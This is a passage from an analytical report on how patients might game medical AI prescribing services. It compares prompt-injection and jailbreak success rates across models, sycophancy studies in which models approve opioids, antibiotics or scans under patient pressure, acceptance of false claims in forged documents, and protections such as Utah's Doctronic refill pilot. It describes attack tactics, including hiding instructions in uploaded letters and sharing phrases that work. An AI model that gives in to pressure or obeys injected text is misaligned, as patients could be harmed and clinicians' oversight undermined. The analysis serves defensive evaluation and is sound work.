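Resistance has improved quickly in OpenAI's own tests. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, those for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Sol from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

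| Model, with date of report | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | 0.01% | 2.87% |

About one in 10,000 direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the model reads. A patient trying to game a service built on that model might therefore have more success hiding an attack in an uploaded letter than typing one.

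These attacks came from the same family of attackers that OpenAI used in training, so the results partly measure how well the models learned to resist attacks like those they had already seen. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, got less favorable results when it tried 1,810 selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra in scenarios that involved coding, using a computer and using other software. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had collected the attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to the new model. Adapted attacks might succeed more often.

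Anthropic's models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for these attacks. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the company's system card, adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

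Success rates still depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. So a medical service can't assume that a low rate in coding will also apply to a chatbot that reads referral letters and renews prescriptions.

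A newer model isn't always more secure either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its November models. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI responded to the regressions by making both models more cautious about high-risk requests. A clinic that switched to a newer model without repeating its own tests could therefore lose protection without noticing.

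Unlike the image researchers, OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability when it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks, and it checked separately that the model was not refusing legitimate requests. This is probably because a command planted in an email is seldom useful for the task, whereas the faint patterns that an image model has to ignore in an X-ray help with the diagnosis. Medical documents may be harder, because a genuine referral letter also contains requests, such as for the clinic to continue a patient's treatment.

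The results for language models support the first view more than the Go results do. Training on a large and varied set of attacks has made new ones much less likely to succeed, apparently with few drawbacks. But *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an ongoing effort by OpenAI to find and patch attacks on its web browser before criminals use them. In July 2026, as it trained stronger attackers, the company was still finding new threats that could break existing models.

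### Patients have fewer tries and less skill

Researchers call a defence broken if an expert with plenty of time can get past it. A medical service can set a lower standard, because most of its users lack the skill and patience to do that. The attacker that won 81% of games against KataGo took about 1,400 days of computing on a single specialised chip, which is more effort than anyone would make for one sick note.

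Suppose that 15,000 of the weight-loss service's 50,000 applicants try to manipulate its chatbot, three times each, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If one attempt in ten works, about 4,000 of them get the drug. If training reduces the success rate to one in 2,000, as in OpenAI's direct tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 22 do. The model would still be insecure by a researcher's standard, but the number of applicants who manipulate it successfully would fall by more than 99%. Patients are also much weaker attackers than the program OpenAI used, so the number would be even smaller.

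Persistence seems to have helped less against Claude Opus 4.6 than one might expect. If every attempt on the computer task had had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, but it took about 200. Some scenarios were probably easy to break and others very hard, so a patient who fails a few times with one approach may gain little by repeating it.

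Sharing matters more than persistence. In the example, if 50 people a day copied one phrase that works, they would exceed the 22 successes on the first day. Only the person who finds the phrase needs skill. The Go researcher who beat superhuman programs by hand was a strong player, but he was copying a strategy that a computer had found. A seller with thousands of customers could afford a search that no single patient would pay for. Patients may also get help from AI. OpenAI keeps its attacking model private, but applicants to online pharmacies already use AI tools to edit their photographs, and similar tools could help them write to a chatbot.

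Whether training makes gaming a medical AI hard enough to deter patients depends on how quickly tricks spread and how quickly the developer removes them. Results from Go offer some hope that developers can remove them quickly, since learning to resist a known attack took far less computation than finding it. A medical developer would still have to notice the attack first.

All of this evidence concerns patients who try to make the model misread what they send. The image experiments use altered pictures in which a person can still see the right answer. The language-model tests mostly use planted or overriding instructions, which a model can learn to ignore. In every case, the developers knew the correct response during training, and the input still contained enough information for the model to find it.

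A consistent lie leaves nothing in the input to reveal it, and none of these experiments shows a model detecting one. If better training stopped applicants from talking the chatbot into an approval, many would probably type a false weight instead.

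## Is AI easier to game than a clinician?

When a patient argues for a drug, a doctor or a model only has to keep to a decision that was right in the first place, but if the patient lies to get it, they have to notice that the facts are wrong. Researchers have tested both tactics on models and on doctors, but in separate experiments with different patients and illnesses.

### Pressing a model for treatment

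*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 language models the role of an emergency doctor. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played patients who each wanted something that guidelines advise against. One had hurt their back lifting something three days earlier and asked for opioids. Another had a blocked nose and facial pain, probably from a virus, and asked for antibiotics. A third had an ordinary migraine and asked for a CT scan. Each doctor model received instructions to be empathetic and the relevant guideline, so it didn't have to work out the right answer.

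The patient kept asking for ten exchanges, even when refused, using one of five tactics: expressing fear, saying that friends or other doctors had agreed to the treatment, challenging the doctor's judgment, acting as if the matter were already settled, or citing research. Each model completed 75 conversations. A panel of three other models judged whether the doctor had given in, and two physicians who read 95 of the conversations almost always agreed with the panel.

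The table shows how often some of the models gave in.

| Doctor model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32% | 52% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 19 | 27% | 38% | 44% | 36% |

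Success depended far more on the model than on the tactic. Average success rates for the five tactics ranged only from 35% to 39%, although the experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about 15 points. The models generally approved requests for opioids less often than requests for scans, perhaps because the harm from an unnecessary scan is less obvious. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but ordered about half of the scans, so people running a service can't assume that a model will be equally strict about every kind of request.

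In the experiment, which Peng and colleagues ran in October 2025, newer and larger models did not consistently do better. The small GPT-4.1 nano gave in 9% of the time, less often than the newer GPT-5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest OpenAI model tested, gave in 64% of the time, less often than Llama 4 Maverick. Peng and colleagues did not test this pattern formally.

### Tests of later models

Larger models have had a clearer advantage in later experiments, but they still give in sometimes. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) used 600 scripted conversations in which a user tries to get a model to agree with an unsafe belief, for example about a medicine or about ignoring a symptom. The user's first message raises the belief without pressure, and the next four are increasingly forceful. Across 20 models, the share of answers that supported the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% after the first message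 to 58.5% after the second, which appeals to personal experience, and 75.7% after the last, which demands agreement.

Many of those models were small, and Joy and Farhan counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even if it also included warnings. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, with 22% of its answers unsafe. But it gave at least one unsafe answer in half of its conversations, and a patient who wants a prescription needs only one. The models resisted demands for medicines and treatments somewhat better than arguments against seeking care.

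*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. The simulated patient described the symptoms and then insisted three times that they had a particular disease, without adding new facts. Someone who wants a drug that doctors prescribe only for that disease might do much the same. When the disease was wrong but plausible, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named a disease that doesn't exist, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and the older Gemma 3 27B accepted it in 50%.

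A model that resists the patient's own diagnosis may still change its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible but wrong disease, usually to something the patient had not suggested. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but the patient had given no medical reason for them.

Even the flagship models of summer 2026 sometimes gave in to pressure. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared 20 model configurations under five levels of pressure, using questions about ten patients' records. Smaller models generally failed more often as the pressure grew, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 gave in only occasionally. Companies have since released stronger models, which may be even harder to pressure.

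### Pressing a doctor for treatment

Doctors give in too, often after a single request. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz and colleagues (2005) sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in three American cities. The actors described either major depression or adjustment disorder, which is a reaction to a stressful event. The case for an antidepressant is weaker for adjustment disorder. The actors asked for a particular brand, asked for medicine without naming a brand, or made no request. The table shows how often they received an antidepressant.

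| Condition | Named a brand | Asked for medicine in general | Made no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 53% | 76% | 31% |
| Adjustment disorder | 55% | 39% | 10% |

For adjustment disorder, naming a brand made a prescription more than five times as likely. But giving in to a request isn't always a mistake. Among actors portraying major depression, 98% of those who made a general request were offered at least minimally acceptable care, such as an antidepressant, a referral or an early follow-up, compared with 56% of those who asked for nothing. If developers trained a model to ignore requests, patients who are right about what they need could lose this benefit.

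McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) showed 192 American doctors films of professional actors playing patients with sciatica or knee osteoarthritis, then asked how they would treat them. Using films meant that every doctor saw the same performance. Half of the sciatica patients mentioned that they had taken a spouse's leftover oxycodone and that it had worked. The other half asked only for help with the pain. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017) reports that 20% of doctors would prescribe oxycodone to patients who mentioned it, compared with 1% for those who didn't. For the knee patients, asking for Celebrex, an anti-inflammatory drug, raised the share of doctors who would prescribe it from 24% to 53%.

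The hint about oxycodone mainly affected which opioid the doctors chose. They would have given some narcotic to 66% of the patients who mentioned oxycodone and to 55% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Opioids for back pain are the closest match between the experiments on models and those on doctors. The models gave in 27% of the time on average, while 20% of the doctors would have prescribed the drug the patient mentioned. But the doctors heard one hint from a patient with convincing symptoms of a trapped nerve, at a time when American doctors prescribed opioids more freely. The models were given a guideline against opioids and faced ten rounds of argument from a patient with an uncomplicated strain.

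The trials with doctors included some patients who made no specific request, but Peng and colleagues' experiment did not. Its results therefore show how often models gave the wrong treatment under pressure, but not how much of that was due to the pressure. Doctors often prescribe badly even when patients don't pressure them. In *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, a field experiment in China, about two-thirds of primary-care doctors prescribed antibiotics to pseudopatients with a common cold.

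Despite these differences, the most resistant models are probably harder to pressure than an ordinary doctor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused through all ten rounds in every conversation, whereas one sentence changed what many doctors prescribed. The least resistant models are probably much easier to pressure than a doctor, since Mistral Medium 3.1 gave every patient what they asked for.

### Patients who invent symptoms

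Luo and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on models that face false information. They varied five aspects of the simulated patient's behaviour:

- whether the patient's story was consistent and true
- how well the patient understood the illness
- how clearly the patient spoke
- how much the patient disclosed
- how cooperative the patient was

Each had a moderate and an extreme version. Occasional contradictions lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, while invented symptoms lowered it by 22. The next table compares inventing symptoms with withholding information, the extreme form of poor disclosure.

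| Doctor model | Cooperative patient | Patient withholds facts | Patient invents symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 68.9% | 56.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model when patients cooperated, but its accuracy fell the most when they invented symptoms. A model's accuracy with honest patients is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles dishonest ones.

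When patients both lied and withheld facts, average accuracy fell to about 40%, a bigger drop than the separate results would suggest. In the positional vertigo case, all five models made the right diagnosis when the patient only lied or only withheld facts, but four diagnosed a small stroke when the patient did both. The patient had hidden the facts that would have exposed the false story, such as how briefly the dizziness lasted. Someone who wants a drug has reason to do the same, by inventing a condition that qualifies them for it and leaving out one that rules it out.

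A routine question sometimes led a model to the right diagnosis despite a patient's lies. One patient had a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug but invented a headache and a stiff neck, which pointed to meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked what medicines the patient took, learned about the antipsychotic and made the right diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and Gemini never asked. The question belongs in any medical history, so Claude didn't need to suspect a lie to ask it.

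### False statements in medical language

A patient can also put false information into a document. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether models accept false medical claims and whether the style of the text matters. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, they added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, collected health myths from Reddit, and used 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk.

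Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the study ran more than 3.4 million queries on 20 models, though Mount Sinai's announcement mentions only nine models and more than a million queries. The models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. They were almost 20 percentage points less likely, on average, to accept a claim when told that many people believed it, but more likely to accept it when told that a senior clinician had confirmed it.

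This suggests that someone trying to game a medical AI would do better with a forged doctor's letter than with a story about what worked for a friend. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. The Reddit myths were already common, so the models had probably seen corrections of them in training, whereas the researchers made up the claims in the notes. The false claims were also mostly about medicine in general, so a well-informed reader could recognise them as wrong. A forged letter could instead give a false blood pressure, which neither a model nor a doctor could detect from medical knowledge alone.

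GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while some other models accepted more than 60%. Medical training didn't reliably help. One medical model accepted none, but only because it refused almost everything.

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) tests medical models that read images by showing them fabricated evidence. In one example, two prescriptions are identical except for the diagnosis field, which reads "NO" on one and "YES" on the other. A patient could make that change with the tools that applicants to online pharmacies already use to edit their photographs.

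### How well clinicians spot a lie

Clinicians are poor at detecting lies from conversation alone. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* reports that professional lie-catchers are right 45% to 60% of the time, with an average of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* cites a 2006 meta-analysis in which forensic psychologists and detectives did no better than people without their training. It adds that doctors who suspect malingering often hesitate to say so, because they may be wrong and miss a treatable illness.

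The actors in the antidepressant trial were hard to spot too. The doctors had agreed to take part in the study, but they suspected an actor in only 13% of visits.

Warning clinicians about fakes can lead them to misjudge genuine patients. *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment that sent six actors with feigned post-traumatic stress disorder to a treatment centre. At first the clinicians did not detect them. After being warned that some patients were impostors, they identified half of the actors but also misclassified 57% of the genuine patients. Six actors are too few to measure a detection rate, but the clinicians' suspicion was clearly unreliable.

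Models respond to warnings in a similar way. Li and colleagues told models to avoid certain mistakes, such as accepting a patient's false claim or self-diagnosis without checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made 5 of these mistakes instead of 14, but its unnecessary corrections of ordinary patients rose from 0 to 23. GPT-5 already made few mistakes, and its unnecessary corrections rose from 1 to 6. These counts came from another model, whose judgments matched those of human reviewers only about 78% of the time.

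Doctors may not act on their suspicions. In the oxycodone experiment, 21% of doctors who heard the hint listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of those who didn't. Doctors who listed it were more likely than the others to ask about past substance abuse, but about as willing to prescribe a narcotic (61% and 60%). In longer interviews, 52 of the 95 doctors who had heard the hint mentioned drug-seeking, but only two concluded it was the most likely explanation. Most of the others thought the patient seemed truthful and the story fitted.

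Luo and colleagues found much the same weakness in models, which reason from a false story as if it were true. There is little reason to think a doctor with only the patient's words to go on would catch many more lies than a good model.

### What doctors can do that the models could not

Doctors usually have more evidence than what a patient tells them. Several who watched the sciatica film said they would prescribe a few days' supply and learn more before prescribing again. One proposed about 12 pills, then a scan and a physical examination that might show the patient "doesn't have what he doesn't have". Others relied on what they would know about a regular patient after several years.

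The experiments on models removed these advantages. Luo and colleagues offered no physical examination or laboratory tests, and they left out 22 of their 107 original cases because no model could diagnose them from a conversation. A doctor who can examine the patient would have the greatest advantage in those cases. The models in Peng and colleagues' experiment had no past relationship with the patient and no colleague to consult. These experiments are a fair test of a chatbot that works alone, but not of one that prepares a case for a doctor.

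Simulated patients also differ from real ones. *The Average Patient* (2026) cites an experiment in which simulated patients with eating disorders scored at or near the maximum on a questionnaire, so their scores did not show who was more seriously ill. Results also depend on which model plays the patient. Before their main experiment, Luo and colleagues checked how well four models could play a difficult patient. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine scripted behaviours, while GPT-5.1 carried out only two and was mostly cooperative. With GPT-5.1 as the patient, the doctor models would probably have looked much more robust.

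A simulated patient has nothing to gain and follows its script even when the script isn't working, while a person who wants a drug may change tactics, give up or ask a friend for advice. The simulations may therefore understate what patients can do, although few real patients would argue for ten rounds.

### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether AI is easier to game, researchers could hire actors, as in the antidepressant trial, and have each one request the same drug from doctors and from an AI service already in use. Each actor would play an honest patient who qualifies, an honest patient who doesn't qualify but argues for the drug, or a patient who lies to qualify. The researchers would therefore know the truth in every case. Results for the honest patients who qualify would show whether a doctor or model resisted the others only by refusing everyone.

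Half of the doctors would see only what the AI receives, such as a form, photographs and a chat. The rest would meet the actors in person and could examine them. Without this division, the experiment could not separate a doctor's judgment from the extra evidence a doctor can collect.

The actors would need a reason to try hard, such as a bonus for each approval, and the freedom to change their approach. A pharmacist working with the researchers would cancel the prescriptions. About 290 attempts in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 30%, if the attempts were independent. That is close to the number of visits in the antidepressant trial. The researchers would need more attempts if they sent several actors to the same doctor, and they would have to test several AI services before drawing conclusions about AI in general.

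Most importantly, the actors would have to be able to try again. Suppose that a lie or an argument succeeds with 20% of doctors and in 4% of chats with a model, and that each attempt is independent. On a single attempt, the model is five times as hard to game. But a patient would have a 67% chance of getting the drug by visiting five doctors, which may take weeks, and a 68% chance by starting 28 chats, which might take an evening. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in all 75 conversations, but this doesn't rule out a 4% failure rate, because a model with that rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result.

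The study should also let some of the actors share what worked. If their success rate then rose quickly with the AI but barely changed with doctors, this would confirm that tricks spread more easily when patients face copies of the same model. If the doctors who saw only the form did no better than the AI, but those who met the actors did much better, the doctors' advantage would come from the examination. A service that uses AI could then gain much of that advantage by having someone examine its patients.

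## What protections outside the model achieve, and what they cost honest patients

A physical examination helps because the patient doesn't control what the doctor finds. A service can get some of that benefit without a doctor in the room by taking its evidence from someone other than the patient, or by restricting what the model may do with the evidence it receives. These protections keep working when the model's judgement fails, but honest patients have to go through them too.

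The table shows how the main protections affect a subtly altered image, false evidence, and text that injects instructions or argues with the model.

| Protection | Altered image | False evidence | Injection or persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh-in, laboratory test or dispensing record | Stops it for the fact checked | Mostly stops it for the fact checked | No effect unless a fixed rule demands the result |
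| Image hash made at capture | Stops later changes | Stops edited pictures, not staged ones | No effect |
| Fixed rule outside the model | Limits the damage | Depends on where the rule gets its facts | Can't override the rule |
| Limit on what the model may grant | Less to gain | Less to gain | Less to gain |
| Human review | Usually stops it | Little effect if the reviewer sees the same material | Usually stops it |
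| Limit on attempts | Slows the search | Slows the search | Slows the search |
| Audit afterwards | Can find repeated tricks | Needs new evidence | Can find repeated tricks |

### Evidence the patient doesn't control

How hard evidence is to fake depends largely on how it reaches the service. If a laboratory sends a blood result directly, a patient would have to deceive the laboratory. If she uploads a picture of the result, she could edit it first. Some British pharmacies insist on a live video call because it rules out old and edited pictures, but it doesn't reveal a weight hidden under clothing.

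Dispensing records list the medicines pharmacies have given a patient. She can't easily invent an entry, because she would have to get the drug first. But the records don't show whether she took it, still needs it or has since developed a condition that makes it dangerous.

Hashing, the fingerprinting that Finlayson and colleagues suggested for hospital images, protects the picture file. A clinic's camera can compute a short code from a picture when it takes it and store the code where the patient can't change it. The service can then detect invisible changes and ordinary photo editing.

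If patients take pictures with their own phones, the phone would also have to sign the code to show that a real camera produced the picture. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah passed a law in 2026 that requires this kind of record, which lets a viewer tell a camera picture from a generated one.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the camera made it. An applicant can photograph a heavier friend, and the hash will still match. Hash checks can also reject honest people's photographs, because many apps compress images before sending them, and compression changes the hash just as editing does.

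### Rules, limits and people

A fixed rule is ordinary software that checks the model's decision before it takes effect. It might block any prescription for a drug that isn't on an approved list. The patient's words never reach this software, so she can't argue with it. Doctronic says a rule like this protects its refill system from the kind of request that Mindgard got past its public chatbot.

Other fixed rules depend on what the patient says. "Never prescribe this drug in pregnancy" is just as strict as "never prescribe oxycodone", but the software can apply it only if it knows the patient is pregnant. If it relies on her answer, she can get the drug by lying, even though she can't persuade the software to make an exception.

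Human review has a similar weakness. A doctor who reads the chat will probably notice a command in the middle of it or an approval that makes no sense, but one who sees only a false weight and a convincing photograph has no more information than the model had.

Limits on repeat attempts help against persuasion and guessing. If a chatbot gives in during 4% of chats, as in the earlier example, someone who can start 28 chats has a 68% chance of getting the drug, while someone who can start only three has a 12% chance. Similarly, someone trying to find a threshold among 128 possible values can narrow it only to 32 after two decisions. Limits work only if the service can tell that two accounts belong to the same person, and they do nothing against a trick that one patient passes to the next. They also penalise people who mistype an answer or, like the Swedish patients, get lost and start again.

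Audits check a sample of decisions after they are made, so they are better at finding popular tricks than at catching individuals. If auditors check 5% of approvals, a single liar has a 95% chance of escaping, but a trick that 50 people a day copy would appear about 75 times in a month's sample. The auditors would still need to recognise it, which for a false weight means weighing people rather than rereading their applications. If audits are monthly, the trick could also lead to 1,500 wrong approvals before anyone looked.

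Occasional audits also deter few people unless the penalty is severe. If a drug is worth 100 units to a patient and she has a 5% chance of being audited, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000 units to deter her. A prescribing service can do little more than stop her supply, so it would usually do better to reduce what patients gain by lying successfully.

### Utah's refill pilot

Utah's pilot with Doctronic combines most of these protections. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the pilot's terms. The service opened in January 2026.

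A patient first proves her identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard, so that she can't open several accounts and collect several refills. She then photographs the label on her current medicine. The AI reads the label and turns her away if it can't confirm that the name on it is hers. Next, the system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. After these checks, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses.

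Someone with editing software could fake a label, but the label would still have to match Surescripts records. If Surescripts had no record of the drug, this would presumably count as conflicting information, which also sends a case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

The limits on what the AI may grant probably do even more to prevent gaming. It can only renew a clinician's existing prescription, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and can't change the dose. After a limited number of refills, patients must see a clinician. The list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, injected drugs, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the state, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A person who wants opioids therefore can't get them from the system by lying.

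The list still includes sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, which some patients might be tempted to lie to get. It originally included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed butalbital, along with flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Pavelle told a reporter for Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that he hopes to add injected drugs later, and mentioned GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Wegovy. Adding them would make the system much more attractive to people like the British applicants who edit their photographs, although they would still need an earlier prescription.

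Patients renewing a genuine prescription may hide a side effect, a pregnancy or a new illness from the AI because they want to keep taking the drug. Identity checks and label photographs don't help with this, because the patient's identity and prescription are both genuine.

Doctors review the AI's work in three phases. Under the original agreement, they checked every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy, and would check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it was sent. They would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later changed the first phase so that each group of drugs moves to the second phase separately, after doctors have checked 250 prescriptions in that group. With nine groups, for instance, doctors would check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, instead of those for the first 250 patients.

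Gradual release of this kind is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes. But if doctors found no bad renewals among 250, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. The timing also doesn't help against gaming, because doctors supervise most strictly at the beginning, when patients know least about what the AI accepts. By the time patients have learned this and told their friends, doctors may be checking only one renewal in ten.

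### The demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, whose members are doctors and physician assistants, complained that it heard about the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because it is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without reassessment, the board said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for years.

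The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch, and invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. They added that they could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet its safety benchmarks.

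This addressed the worry about patients in April better than the worry about what would happen later. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the doctors' reviews but objected to the plan to stop requiring approval in advance. It also warned that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't prove that the AI is safe to work alone. Neither the board nor the state discussed patients who might lie to get a refill. But a doctor who sees a patient regularly has more chances to notice a hidden problem, so the board's argument applies to gaming as well.

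Critics also wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that a record can contain much that Surescripts lacks, such as laboratory results, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's suspicion that a patient is passing drugs to others. But it declined to make records compulsory.

The office's main reason was that ordinary refills often happen without them. Emergency doctors and telehealth companies frequently prescribe for people whose history they can't see. In busy practices, a covering doctor may approve a queue of refills with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of most uncontrolled drugs without a prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. The office thought it would be unfair to hold the AI to a standard that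 several existing ways of getting a refill don't meet.

The office also worried about access, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. A strict rule would have excluded fewer people than that, because it would also have let in anyone who accepted a free video appointment. The office admitted that its comparison was imperfect. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past records also matter most in refills for long-term illness.

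In the end, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have the free appointment, and record the reason when they decline. This does little to prevent gaming, because a patient with something to hide can decline. For some riskier drugs, the office proposed checks that a patient can't decline. People taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel would get a first supply of 30 days, see a doctor at about 90 days, and need current laboratory results on file. People taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the office's claim that the list excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, but they are a good defence against concealment, because a blood test can reveal an abnormal potassium level even if the patient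 denies feeling unwell.

### What the published results measure

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest. In 97% of cases, either that doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors.

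These figures are encouraging, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a higher standard for a separate pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs. That pilot requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. However, doctors don't always agree with each other. In the slides State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed among themselves, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

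None of these figures measures resistance to gaming. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient hid a dangerous side effect, the AI would recommend the refill, the doctor would approve it, and the case would count as an agreement. In the earlier notation, the results estimate how often f(x) matches h(x), but not how often either matches the truth t. To measure gaming, the state would need to compare some patients' answers with their health records or blood tests, or send in testers who lie.

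Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals unnecessary, or about nine in every 100 requests. An unnecessary referral in this pilot means the patient spends some time with a doctor. The state office welcomed this rate for a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, it would need to check that it wasn't also approving more dishonest requests.

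Some patients are excluded before they can appear in the results. *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (Drug Topics, 2026) notes that the process requires internet access and a photograph of an old label, which may exclude people who are uncomfortable with technology. Someone who has thrown the bottle away may also need the refill just as much as someone who kept it.

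### A first prescription for acne

In October 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets an AI write initial prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's app treats acne in adults, from $4.99 a month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the launch and, like the other agreements, is not a state endorsement.

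Doctronic can check a request against a doctor's earlier prescription, but Nolla has no such record. Its AI relies on pictures of the patient's face and answers to set questions, then chooses from treatments that doctors have approved in advance. Nolla is therefore more vulnerable to false evidence and depends more on limiting what patients can gain by deceiving it.

Patients gain little by gaming the AI, because it may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes severe birth defects. Some adults without acne may want tretinoin because it is a popular treatment for wrinkles, but giving it to them would do little harm. Fixed rules also stop the AI from treating anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The rules on age and pregnancy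 are reliable only if the service checks the facts or the patient tells the truth.

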